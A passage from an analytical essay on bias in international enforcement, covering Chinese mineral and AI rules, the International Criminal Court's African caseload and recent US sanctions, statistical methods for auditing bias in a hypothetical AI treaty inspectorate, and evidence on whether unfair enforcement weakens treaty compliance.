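China also uses its place in the supply chain against other countries. It is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Standard. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military and electronic uses. Other countries could still apply for licences.

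In October 2025 China went further and announced that foreign-made goods could need a Chinese licence if rare earths from China made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials were to decide case by case whether to license uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. Like the American rule on foreign-made chips, the Chinese rule claimed authority over trade between two other countries. China suspended both measures for a year that November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, which suggests the measures were at least partly bargaining tools. Beijing's objection to exclusive groupings would be more persuasive if China supplied critical minerals to all buyers on the same terms.

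China imposes more legal duties on its own developers than the White House accord does. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, and services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. But much of the regulation concerns political content, including a duty to uphold "core socialist values". The measures set no limit on training compute and exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model for internal use without breaking them.

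The chip controls, mineral controls and domestic measures described here would not have stopped a dangerous training run by a leading developer in the country that imposed them. The United States and China can at least retaliate against each other, as they did in 2024 and 2025, and then bargain. Malaysia and Brazil have no comparable leverage over either supplier, and their main choices are to accept the terms on offer or look for chips elsewhere.

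## The International Criminal Court and the charge of African bias

The United States writes its own chip controls, decides who has broken them and imposes the penalties. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague separates these jobs. States agreed on its rules in the 1998 Rome Statute, an independent prosecutor brings the cases, and 18 judges from different countries decide them. The court, which opened in 2002, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Despite its independence, it was accused of bias because for nearly twenty years everyone it publicly charged was African.

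### How a case reaches the court

A member state can refer a "situation", such as a war or a wave of political violence, to the prosecutor. The UN Security Council can also refer one, even in a country that never joined the court. Without a referral, the prosecutor needs approval from a panel of judges to start an investigation. The prosecutor then chooses suspects and asks the judges for arrest warrants or summonses.

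Without a Security Council referral, the court generally has jurisdiction only over members' nationals and over crimes committed on members' territory. Under the principle of complementarity, it must leave a case to national courts unless they are unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate or prosecute it.

Selectivity can enter at every step. States choose whether to join, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined. The first three hold vetoes on the Security Council, so they can help refer other non-members to the court while blocking referrals of themselves and their allies. Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014. When the Council referred Darfur, a region of Sudan, in 2005 and Libya in 2011, it barred the court from trying other non-member states' personnel who took part in authorised operations there.

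Complementarity favours states with well-developed legal systems. In 2020 the prosecutor found reason to believe that British soldiers had abused detainees in Iraq, but closed the matter because she could not show that Britain was shielding the soldiers from prosecution. By then, a decade of British inquiries into thousands of allegations had produced no prosecutions.

According to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, the prosecutor's office has long maintained that it selects cases on strict factual criteria, without political influence. Even if that is true, the prosecutor can choose only among the situations that states have left within the court's jurisdiction, and relies on states to make arrests.

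### The caseload by region

The court has opened 18 investigations, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026). By the start of December 2026 it had publicly named 76 suspects.

| Route to the court | Investigations in Africa | Suspects | Investigations elsewhere | Suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral by a state | 5 | 25 | 4 | 9 |
| Referral by the Security Council | 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
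| Prosecutor's initiative | 3 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 58 | 8 | 18 |

The table counts Afghanistan once, under the prosecutor's initiative, although six states made their own referral in 2024.

About three-quarters of the court's suspects come from African investigations, but that share has fallen since 2018. When Cuillerier (2018) counted 11 investigations and 42 defendants, the Georgia investigation was the only one outside Africa, and it had no suspects yet. Judges issued the first warrants in that investigation in June 2022. They have since issued public warrants for 26 people, 18 in investigations outside Africa and eight in the Libyan one.

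### The African Union's complaint

The African Union (AU) turned against the court over Sudan. In March 2009 the judges issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, over atrocities in Darfur, and they added genocide charges the following year. The AU asked the Security Council to suspend the case for a year, as the Rome Statute allows, to protect peace efforts. The Council did not, and in July 2009 the AU told its members not to help arrest Bashir. He later visited several of the court's member states, including Chad, Kenya and South Africa, and none arrested him. The AU had reason to feel slighted, since powers that refused to join the court had helped bring a case against an African president and then did not grant Africa's request to pause it. Bashir lost power in 2019, but Sudan has not handed him over to the court.

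The Kenyan case began on the prosecutor's own initiative. Violence after the 2007 election killed more than 1,000 people, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC situations and cases*, and Kenya failed to set up a special tribunal. Two of the suspects, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, had backed opposite sides in 2007 but ran together in 2013 and became president and deputy president. That year the AU declared that no sitting head of state should have to appear before an international court, and its chairman, Ethiopia's prime minister, accused the court of hunting Africans because of their race. The prosecutor later dropped the charges against Kenyatta, complaining that Kenya's government had withheld evidence, and the case against Ruto also collapsed.

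The AU's demand for equal treatment conflicted with its demand for immunity for sitting presidents. Equal treatment would have meant more charges against leaders on other continents, while immunity would have protected powerful people everywhere, including those accused of killing Africans.

In January 2017 the AU adopted a non-binding strategy for collective withdrawal from the court, with no set date. Nigeria, Senegal and several other members entered reservations. Burundi, the only African state to complete a withdrawal in that period, left in October 2017, two days after judges had secretly authorised an investigation there. The investigation has yet to produce a public suspect. South Africa had given notice in 2016 but revoked it after its High Court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval. The Gambia, whose information minister had called the ICC the "International Caucasian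 Court", reversed its withdrawal in 2017 under a new president.

### What the replies establish

The court's defenders reply that African governments asked for many of the cases. Uganda, the Central African Republic (twice), Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo referred their own situations to the court. The ICC's *The Court Today* (2024) dates the Congolese referral to April 2004, two months before the prosecutor opened an investigation.

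These referrals are good evidence against the claim that outsiders imposed the court on Africa, but they also let governments use the court against their enemies. All five suspects in the Ugandan investigation belonged to the Lord's Resistance Army, the rebel group that Uganda was fighting, although human rights groups had also accused the Ugandan army of serious crimes. A prosecutor who charges the host government's soldiers risks losing the cooperation the investigation needs.

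Defenders also point to the victims. Fatou Bensouda, the court's Gambian prosecutor from 2012 to 2021, said in 2013 that nobody denied that crimes had happened in the places she was investigating, according to the University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court*. She wanted people to put more effort into justice for the victims than into arguing for the accused. That is a strong reason to keep the African cases, but it does not explain why the court had no cases outside Africa.

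Smeulers, Weerdesteijn and Holá (2015), in *The selection of situations by the ICC*, tested whether the prosecutor's office had chosen the gravest situations open to it. They used existing data to compare the seriousness of crimes committed in different countries since 2002, and concluded that, within the limits of the court's jurisdiction, the office had largely focused on the gravest situations.

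Their result makes it less likely that prosecutors singled out Africa, but it takes the court's jurisdiction as given. The study therefore does not treat the lack of a Syria investigation as evidence of prosecutorial bias, because a Security Council veto kept crimes there from reaching the court. A comparison of countries also cannot detect one-sided choices of suspects within a country, which critics alleged in Uganda. The study is consistent with prosecutors choosing reasonably among the situations open to them, after states had already made the court's jurisdiction unequal.

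### Warrants for suspects from powerful states

In March 2020, appeal judges authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that covered American soldiers and intelligence officers as well as the Taliban and Afghan forces. The first Trump administration sanctioned Bensouda that September, and Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. Five months later her successor, the British lawyer Karim Khan, announced that he would concentrate on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State and "deprioritise" the rest. He cited limited resources and the scale of those groups' crimes, both legitimate reasons. But his decision favoured suspects whose government had sanctioned his predecessor, and outsiders could not tell how much the sanctions had influenced him. The judges have since issued warrants for four Taliban leaders but none for Americans. Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC* (2026)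 reports that the court has now closed its investigation of American personnel.

The court was bolder over Ukraine and Gaza. In March 2023 its judges issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children, and in November 2024 they issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over crimes in Gaza. Putin and Netanyahu deny the charges, and both were still free and in office at the end of November 2026. Russia and Israel are not members of the court, but Ukraine had accepted its jurisdiction and Palestine had joined in 2015.

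Some Western governments then applied a double standard of their own. Biden called the warrant for Putin justified and the request for a warrant for Netanyahu "outrageous". France had supported the case against Putin, but suggested that Netanyahu might have immunity because Israel is not a member of the court, which is also true of Russia.

Some members have also failed to arrest suspects. Putin visited Mongolia in 2024 and Tajikistan in 2025, and Netanyahu visited Hungary in 2025. Italian police detained a Libyan suspect, Osama Njeem, in January 2025, and the Italian government flew him home two days later. By contrast, Germany arrested another Libyan, Khaled El Hishri, that July and surrendered him in December, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators.

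Of the 18 suspects outside Africa, only former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte is in custody. One has died and 16 are at large. The Philippines left the court in 2019, but the court can still try crimes committed while the country was a member. In March 2025, after Duterte had left office and his family's alliance with President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had broken down, Marcos's government arrested him and sent him to The Hague. His trial over killings in his "war on drugs" opened there on 30 November 2026. Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, was also brought before the court only after a rival took power, and the judges acquitted him. Former leaders with powerful enemies at home are evidently much easier to arrest than sitting leaders who control an army.

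### American sanctions and the new withdrawals

The second Trump administration began sanctioning court officials in February 2025. By August 2026 it had sanctioned nine of the 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, Khan and another member of the prosecutor's office, according to the Associated Press's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026). One sanctioned judge, Kimberly Prost of Canada, lost the use of her credit cards.

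On 9 October the administration sanctioned the whole court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." Temporary licences allow many routine payments until 7 April 2027, but the court is already replacing Microsoft software and looking for a bank beyond the reach of the sanctions, as Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) describes. It also has no permanent chief prosecutor, because it ousted Khan in July.

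Washington wants the court to try only nationals of member states, according to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026). The United States argues that a treaty should not expose the citizens of a country that never accepted it to prosecution. The court's supporters answer that any state may try foreigners for crimes on its own soil, and can delegate that power to an international court. Trump's position is more consistent than Biden's, since the change would protect Putin as well as Netanyahu. But it would also make a formal rule of the immunity that powerful non-members already have in practice.

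Russia and China appear to share some of the American concerns. In November the leaders of all three countries adopted a declaration that stressed state consent and officials' immunity and said that the ICC and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction", according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026). Magyar Hírlap's *Trump ellen fordultak a G7 országok* (2026) reported that Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Denmark and the Netherlands have rejected the sanctions in a joint statement. Diplomats from member states have privately discussed limiting the prosecution of sitting leaders of non-member states. A formal amendment would need a two-thirds vote and then ratification, and Infokava reports that no vote is likely before December 2027.

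Seven states have formally begun to leave the court, though each remains a member for a year after giving notice. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced their exit in September 2025, denouncing "neocolonial repression", and notified the UN in June 2026. allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026) notes that they did not mention the growing condemnation of atrocities by their own forces. Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) reports that Venezuela and Chad followed in July, both alleging bias, then the Pacific island state of Naoero (formerly Nauru), and Tajikistan on 23 November. By contrast, Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, cancelled his country's withdrawal days before it would have taken effect on 2 June, according to The Brussels Times' *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC* (2026).

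These departures are weak evidence about whether the court has become more legitimate in Africa. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) reports that Chad announced its decision four days after an American official asked it to reconsider its membership. The court was already investigating Venezuela and Mali, and had criticised Tajikistan for letting Putin leave. But the three West African governments were still making the old accusation after the court issued warrants for Putin and Netanyahu. South Africa, by contrast, joined four other states in asking the court to investigate crimes in the Palestinian territories, seven years after trying to leave the court itself. Pursuing powerful suspects probably won the court some respect among its former critics, but it also gave stronger governments a reason to attack it.

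An AI inspectorate with an independent head could likewise announce that an American or Chinese developer had broken a limit. The announcement alone might have some effect. Putin, for example, stayed away from a 2023 summit in South Africa, which would have had a duty to arrest him under the ICC's warrant. Any further penalty would depend on governments. They could bar a developer's products from their own markets without its government's help, whereas the ICC cannot hold a trial without the defendant. But they would lose those products and risk retaliation. If the inspectorate relied on the accused country's banks, software or cloud computing, it would also be vulnerable to the kind of pressure the ICC now faces.

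## How to measure bias in enforcement

Critics of the ICC counted how many of its suspects came from African investigations. That count cannot show bias by itself, because it leaves out the crimes the court did not pursue. A fair measure is based on how likely each violation was to bring a penalty. An enforcer favours its allies if their violations are less likely to bring a penalty than comparable violations by other states.

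Provided the enforcer punishes only violations it has detected, that probability has two parts:

P(punished | violation) = P(detected | violation) × P(punished | detected)

The vertical bar means "given". Bias can enter through either part.

Bias in enforcement is usually hard to measure because enforcers record what they punished, but nobody records everything they could have punished. Duck of Minerva's *Shaming without naming* (2019), for example, describes a dataset of every public condemnation by 27 international organisations between 1980 and 2015. The dataset shows which governments the organisations condemned. To find out which ones they spared, a researcher needs a separate count of violations as the denominator.

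### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a treaty body has recorded 100 violations of an AI agreement, 50 by allies of a great power and 50 by other states. The allies committed 10 severe violations, such as training runs far above the limit, and 40 minor ones, such as late reports. The other states committed 40 severe and 10 minor violations. The body punishes 80% of recorded severe violations and 10% of recorded minor ones, whoever commits them.

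| Group | Severity | Recorded violations | Penalties | Recorded rate | Actual violations | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | Severe | 10 | 8 | 80% | 20 | 40% |
| Allies | Minor | 40 | 4 | 10% | 80 | 5% |
| Allies | All | 50 | 12 | 24% | 100 | 12% |
| Others | Severe | 40 | 32 | 80% | 40 | 80% |
| Others | Minor | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| Others | All | 50 | 33 | 66% | 50 | 66% |

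According to the body's records, it punished 24% of the allies' violations and 66% of the others'. The allies' violations were mostly minor, which explains the whole gap, even though it looks like gross favouritism. A statistician can remove this effect by applying each group's punishment rates for minor and severe violations to the same mix of cases. If half the violations in each group were severe, the overall rate would be 45% for both.

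The last two columns of the table add a second assumption, that half of the allies' violations were never detected. The allies would then have committed 100 violations, in the same proportions as the recorded ones, with the 12 penalties spread over all of them. A severe violation by an ally would have had a 40% chance of bringing a penalty, half the chance of one by another state. If both groups had the same mix of cases, the overall penalty rates would be 22.5% for allies and 45% for other states. This gap would not appear in the body's own records, which omit the undetected violations.

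Adjusting for severity can also hide bias if the enforcer decides what counts as severe. In the earlier example of 50 recorded violations by allies, officials might have labelled 20 severe ones as minor to avoid a quarrel. The allies would then have committed 30 severe violations and received 10 penalties for them (eight for the 10 labelled severe and two for the 20 labelled minor), a rate of 33%, but the official rate would still be 80%. Outside experts can check for this by grading the severity of violations in a sample of case files with the states' names removed.

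### Estimating what inspectors missed

Nobody can count undetected violations, but there are several ways to estimate them. Economists who study police searches compare how often searches of different groups find something illegal. Suppose inspectors visit 100 data centres in non-aligned states and find violations at 10, then visit 10 in allied states and find violations at four. The higher success rate in allied states suggests that inspectors needed stronger suspicions before visiting an ally, and that they missed more violations there. It doesn't prove bias, because one good informant could have led them to all four.

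Random inspections give better evidence. If inspectors chose some sites by lot in every state and searched them equally thoroughly, the share of sites with violations would be an unbiased estimate of the true share in each group of states. The drawback is that this requires many inspections. If one site in a hundred had a violation, 200 random visits would find about two, which is too few to compare allies with other states.

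A third method, which biologists use to count animals, estimates the total number of violations from two independent sources. Suppose inspectors find 20 violations in allied states, whistleblowers report 15, and six appear on both lists. The inspectors found six of the whistleblowers' 15, or 40%, so their 20 are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 50. This is probably an underestimate, because a developer that is good at hiding a training run from inspectors is probably also good at hiding it from its own staff.

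### Foreign aid and human rights

The clearest statistical evidence of favouritism towards allies comes from foreign aid. Nielsen (2013), in *Rewarding Human Rights?*, studied aid from 17 wealthy donors to 118 developing countries between 1981 and 2004. He scored each recipient government from 0 to 8 (worst) on its use of torture, disappearances, extrajudicial killings and political imprisonment. He then tested whether donors cut aid the following year, controlling for the recipient's income, trade with the donor, wars and other influences.

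When a government's score worsened by one point, donors cut economic aid by about 6% on average, but aid for services such as health and education did not clearly change. The change in economic aid varied widely with the government's ties to the donor. A government without a military alliance with the donor lost about 7% of its economic aid, while an allied government could expect a slight increase. Governments that nearly always voted with the donor at the United Nations received about 9% more, and those that nearly always voted against it lost about 22%.

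These results could help explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether donors punish repression at all. Many had looked at total aid and assumed that donors treated every repressive government alike, so cuts to some countries' economic aid were diluted by aid that continued elsewhere. Nielsen's finding that donors protected allies and voting partners held up well when he changed his measures and methods. Donors also seemed to punish repression more when the *New York Times* covered it heavily and when the repressive state bordered one of their allies, but both effects became statistically insignificant in many of the alternative tests.

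The study's findings still depend on how well its scores measure repression. The scores come from reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, which is part of a donor government. If the State Department understated allies' abuses, some of their violations would be missing from the data. The study also measured promised aid, so it would miss a temporary halt in payments.

It is also hard to know why a donor cut aid. The United States gave Sudan an average of $150 million a year between 1980 and 1987. The first cuts came in 1988 because Sudan had fallen behind on its debts, and repression became the main justification only later. A model that links falling aid to rising repression could count a penalty for unpaid debt as a penalty for repression.

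Simpler comparisons of sanctions also suggest selectivity. *Are All Dictators Equal?* (2013) notes that the United States and the European Union have never sanctioned some of the world's most repressive regimes, but have repeatedly sanctioned authoritarian states with more political competition. If sanctions depended only on the severity of repression, the pattern would be the reverse. The difference may be partly legitimate, however, because outside pressure could do more good in a country that still has an opposition and contested elections.

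### Criticism by other governments

Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, tested for bias without knowing how many violations each country had committed. They studied the Universal Periodic Review, in which every UN member submits its human rights record to other governments for comment. Their statistical model compared how different governments commented on the same country. The country's record was the same for every commenter, so differences in the comments could show whether its friends were gentler.

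Their data covered 41,066 recommendations, which they graded from 1 (praise or a minimal request) to 3 (a demand for specific change). They also had to account for friendly governments being more likely to speak. At the 2008 review of Tunisia, then a dictatorship, 64 states spoke, and more than 50 of them congratulated it.

Governments were milder towards countries that voted like them at the UN. An increase of one standard deviation in voting similarity lowered the average grade by 0.13 points. With voting similarity held constant, a formal military alliance lowered it by only about 0.04 points. Donors were also milder towards countries that received a large share of their aid. The model implies a grade 0.06 to 0.08 points lower for a country that received a tenth of a donor's aid.

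The differences are small on a three-point scale, and allies sometimes criticised one another, making the most demanding kind of recommendation 1,454 times. But the scale measured what a government asked for, so it could miss bias in the choice of topic. Terman later found that, in the same review, geopolitical adversaries were more likely to criticise each other on sensitive issues that undermine a regime's legitimacy. Weak states do this too, and North Korea has used the review to praise its political friends and shame its opponents.

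This design can show that friends and adversaries judge the same country differently, but not which of them is right. Friends may be excusing abuses, adversaries may be exaggerating them, or both. The review also produces only public statements, and a government that is gentle in public may be pressing its ally in private. If governments reviewed each other's developers under an AI treaty, a gap between American and Chinese assessments of a Saudi data centre would likewise show that politics had influenced at least one of them, but finding out which would take an independent inspection.

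### Enforcement by international bodies

A government acting alone can easily favour its friends, but an international body has many members and often a written mandate. In a 2006 article covering 1977 to 2001, James Lebovic and Erik Voeten studied the UN Commission on Human Rights, a body of member states that the UN replaced that year. They found that political ties influenced which states the commission condemned during the Cold War, but that its choices followed violations more closely afterwards. This is evidence that bias can decline without a change in an institution's basic structure, though politics may still have played a part. Terman and Voeten cite the article among the evidence that states are condemned for reasons besides their conduct.

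Beardsley and Schmidt (2012), in *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?*, examined the UN's response to more than 270 international crises between 1945 and 2002. The severity of a crisis and its potential to escalate predicted the extent of UN involvement significantly better than did the private interests of the Security Council's five permanent members, meaning interests unrelated or contrary to the UN's mission.

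This is good evidence against the view that the UN merely serves its most powerful members, but weaker evidence of equal treatment. In the worked example, counting undetected violations, a severe violation is eight times as likely to bring a penalty as a minor one, while being an ally only halves the chance. Severity is therefore the better predictor, even though allies are still treated more leniently. UN involvement in a crisis also differs from punishment, since it includes mediation and other help that a government may welcome.

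Lending by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is closer to treaty enforcement. The IMF pays out most loans in instalments and can suspend them if the borrower misses agreed economic targets. In a 2004 study of African borrowers in the 1990s, Randall Stone found that suspensions were shorter for countries with influence over powerful donors, as measured by American aid, ties to a former colonial power and UN votes. IMF programmes have fairly specific targets, so this suggests that clear rules do not prevent favouritism if powerful members can influence the penalty.

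Other researchers have used temporary seats on the Security Council to test whether political influence brings favours. Countries hold these seats for two years, so a researcher can compare a country's treatment while it has a vote with its treatment before and after. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found in 2009 that countries were more likely to receive IMF programmes while they held a seat. Nielsen cites another study in which temporary members received roughly 60% more American aid than other countries. These comparisons make it harder to attribute the favours to a country's lasting characteristics, such as poverty. But they measure who gets money, and a country can receive a loan for political reasons without having broken any rule.

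International bodies may still be more willing to punish than their members are individually. Nielsen describes a 2009 study in which Lebovic and Voeten argued that powerful states pressed multilateral agencies to withdraw aid from human rights violators but would not make additional cuts of their own. Acting through an agency may let a government punish a partner without taking all the blame.

The evidence on aid is probably the best guide to today's AI chip controls, because in both cases one government decides who receives something valuable and can use it to reward friends. An international AI inspectorate would be more like the UN and the IMF, where the record is mixed. All of this evidence is fairly old. Nielsen's data end in 2004 and Beardsley and Schmidt's in 2002, so they cannot show whether enforcers have become more or less biased since.

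### Records that would let outsiders audit an AI regime

An AI treaty might produce too few penalties to test statistically for bias. Suppose allies commit three serious violations, other states commit three comparable ones, and the treaty body punishes three of the six. If it chose at random, all three penalties would fall on the other states one time in 20. Two penalties for the other states and one for an ally would be almost no evidence of bias, because random choice would give the other states at least two penalties half the time.

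The steps before a penalty would produce more data than penalties alone. Suppose monitoring systems and informants generate 200 alerts about allied data centres and 200 about others, and inspectors follow up 40% of the first group and 60% of the second. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. If the alerts were equally serious and reliable, the gap would be strong evidence of bias, even if the body had not yet punished anyone. The regime would therefore need to keep records of every stage.

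| Record | What it should contain | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Every sign of a possible violation, with its source, date and reliability | Whether officials dismissed more alerts about allies |
| Inspections | Sites chosen, reasons for choosing them, delays and refusals of access | Whether inspectors visited allies less often or less thoroughly |
| Findings | Evidence, severity and the criteria used, including visits that found nothing | Whether officials graded similar violations differently |
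| Responses | Penalties, private warnings and settlements, with dates | Whether allies received milder or slower responses |
| Reasons for inaction | Who decided to stop at each stage, when and why | Whether the same reason would have spared another state |

The auditor would also need a register of chips and large data centres in each state, because ten inspections would be many for a state with 12 large data centres but very few for one with 300.

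The body should decide in advance how auditors will identify a great power's friends. Terman and Voeten found that formal alliances had little effect on criticism once they took UN voting into account, while Nielsen found that both measures mattered. An auditor who chose the definition after seeing the data could pick the one that gave the preferred answer. Publishing results for several definitions would be safer.

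Some of these records would contain trade secrets or intelligence, so the body could not publish them all. It could let auditors with security clearance read the full files and publish totals for each group of states. Governments might still refuse to share the intelligence behind an alert, but the body could record that the alert existed and what officials did about it.

Decisions not to act are the easiest to leave out of the record, because they produce no penalty or public announcement. Officials should write down their reasons when they make the decision, before they know whether anyone will challenge it. If a great power could settle an ally's violation in an unrecorded private meeting, like the one between Nixon and Meir, an auditor would have nothing to examine.

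## Whether unfair enforcement reduces compliance

Even if a treaty body were proven to favour a great power's allies, other members might not change their behaviour, because obeying may suit them or refusing may do them more harm. Anyone who claims that double standards weaken a treaty therefore has to say what states would do differently. States could refuse to join, join and then break the rules, or follow the rules but stop helping to enforce them against others, for instance by ignoring sanctions or withholding information from inspectors.

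### From unequal treatment to changed behaviour

The usual argument that unfair enforcement reduces compliance has four steps. Governments notice that an enforcer has treated similar violations differently, they judge the difference unfair, they feel less obliged to obey, and they comply less. The argument can fail at any step. Other governments may never learn of a private warning to an ally, may accept the reason for leniency, or may have no realistic way to respond. If governments noticed half of all unequal penalties, and each later step followed the previous one half the time, only one in 16 unequal penalties would change any government's behaviour.

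Scholars disagree about whether a sense of obligation affects states at all. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, Ian Hurd (1999) separates three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate. A system that relies on fear needs extensive surveillance, and he expects little compliance when the enforcer isn't looking. Coercion also tends to cause resentment, which makes people less likely to comply voluntarily later. Hurd argues that legitimacy does affect states, because they largely take the norms of sovereignty for granted, and he thinks fear and self-interest explain this poorly. He concedes that nobody can observe a government's motives directly, and that treating a state as able to "feel" the pull of a rule is contentious.

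Thomas Franck began *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988) by asking why nations usually obey international rules when there is little power to force them. He attributed a rule's compliance pull to four properties. Determinacy is the clarity of the text. For example, a 1958 convention let a coastal state claim the seabed as far out as anyone had the technology to exploit it, so the limit was uncertain and kept moving. A 1982 convention instead set the limit by measured distances and depths. Symbolic validation covers the signs that mark a rule as authoritative, such as ceremony or a long history. Adherence is the rule's connection to accepted rules about how states make and interpret law. Coherence means that the rule treats like cases alike and that any exception rests on a principle consistent with the rest of the legal system.

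Unequal enforcement damages coherence most directly. Governments could write an AI training limit clearly, sign it with ceremony and adopt it lawfully, but it would still lose some of its pull if officials penalised one state's training run and excused another's. Franck drew on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of a "checkerboard" law, which protects some people and not others for no principled reason. People may find such a law less acceptable than no law. However, Franck's account gives no way to calculate how much pull a rule loses when one property fails. The NPT's 1967 cut-off date, for example, is very clear but hard to defend in principle, and his theory doesn't settle in advance whether the clarity or the lack of principle matters more.

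Research on individuals offers firmer evidence that fairness encourages obedience. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who considered the police and courts legitimate reported breaking the law less often, and legitimacy mattered more than how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted.

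Tyler relied on people's own accounts of their offences. Governments also differ from Chicago drivers because they take legal advice, change leaders and can sometimes leave the legal system altogether. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg came closer to the international case in a 2019 survey experiment in four countries. They gave people different descriptions of international organisations and found that fair procedures and fair results each made an organisation more legitimate to the public. But fewer qualities affected the legitimacy of security bodies than of economic ones, which is a reason for caution in applying the findings to an AI inspectorate.

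Unequal enforcement can also reduce compliance even if no government feels wronged or doubts the agreement's legitimacy. In the earlier worked example, a severe violation had a 40% chance of being penalized if an ally committed it and an 80% chance if another state did. Suppose the violation is worth 5 to the state that commits it and the penalty is a loss of 10. The expected penalty is 4 for the ally and 8 for the others, so only the ally gains by cheating. The ally's rivals might then break the rule too, because they fear what the ally has built.

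### Joining an unequal treaty

Despite its unfair terms, the NPT has about 190 members, almost as many as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which imposes the same duties on every member. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) describes non-proliferation as a mostly uncontroversial aim. Equal rules evidently aren't necessary for wide membership, which lends some support to the view that such regimes need privileged great powers.

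However, these totals count every state equally, and most NPT members had no serious prospect of building a bomb. India did, and it named the treaty's inequality as a reason for staying out. It also had security reasons, so an equal treaty might not have brought it in. An AI limit would depend far more on the few states with large computing resources than on the total number of members.

Resentment may also show up later, when members are asked to accept further obligations. The states that refuse the Additional Protocol on principle had already accepted ordinary safeguards. An AI treaty would probably need frequent revision, which would give its members many chances to refuse.

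### Keeping the rules

Most NPT members have also kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons. But George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway, which is a reason not to read too much into records like this. They also argued that "deeper" agreements, which require states to depart further from what they would otherwise have done, need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat is greater.

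Their argument weakens the NPT's record as evidence on either side. If a country never wanted a bomb, its compliance shows neither that unequal treatment is harmless nor that the treaty restrained it. Countries such as South Korea, which wanted the option and gave it up, are more informative, and there American pressure seems to have mattered more than any view of the treaty's fairness. A strict limit on AI training would be a deep agreement for the leading developers' governments, since it would forbid training runs that the developers had the means and a strong commercial reason to carry out.

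There is little sign that unfairness caused the known violations of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran all faced wars, regional rivals or hostile great powers, and could have sought nuclear weapons for the same reasons under a treaty that treated all states equally. The effect of unfair enforcement on favoured states is easier to see. Pakistan enriched uranium far beyond the 5% limit that Reagan had asked for, while still receiving American aid. Its rivalry with India already gave it a strong motive, but American leniency removed one reason to stop.

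### Does disarmament encourage non-proliferation?

The longest-running argument about unfairness and compliance concerns the nuclear powers' own duty to disarm. One side of this "linkage" debate expects other states to do more for non-proliferation if the nuclear powers disarm, and less if they don't. Scheinman (2021) describes a dispute that divides NPT members into "rigid camps". Some attribute slow progress on disarmament to bad faith, and others to relations between the major powers.

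Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, reviewed the arguments and concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for non-proliferation. His Belfer Center policy brief, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, describes two ways the conduct of nuclear powers could affect proliferation. In the direct link, a nuclear power's weapons or policies lead another state to seek its own. In the indirect link, other states keep their promises but refuse to help enforce the non-proliferation treaty, which makes it easier to break.

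Knopf's example of a direct link is India, whose elites often cite China's bomb as a reason for their own. The example is a good argument for disarmament but weak evidence about the effects of hypocrisy, since India would have had reason to fear Chinese weapons even if China had never promised to disarm. Fairness matters more to the indirect link, and Knopf considers it the most powerful reason to expect one. Non-nuclear states complain that the nuclear powers ask them to accept new duties but have not kept their own side of the original bargain. Knopf cites research in which unfair treatment provoked strong emotional responses, and infers that some governments might withhold cooperation even when doing so would hurt them.

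Critics reply that the United States and Russia have cut their arsenals deeply since the Cold War without winning noticeably more support. Knopf answers that non-nuclear states care less about numbers than about whether the nuclear powers intend to keep their weapons forever. He may well be right, but this makes his claim harder to test, because intentions are harder to measure than warheads. Other critics expect disarmament to have the opposite effect, by weakening American protection and pushing allies towards building their own bombs. Based on his research, Knopf thinks allies judge security guarantees more by the quality of their relationship with the United States than by the size of its arsenal.

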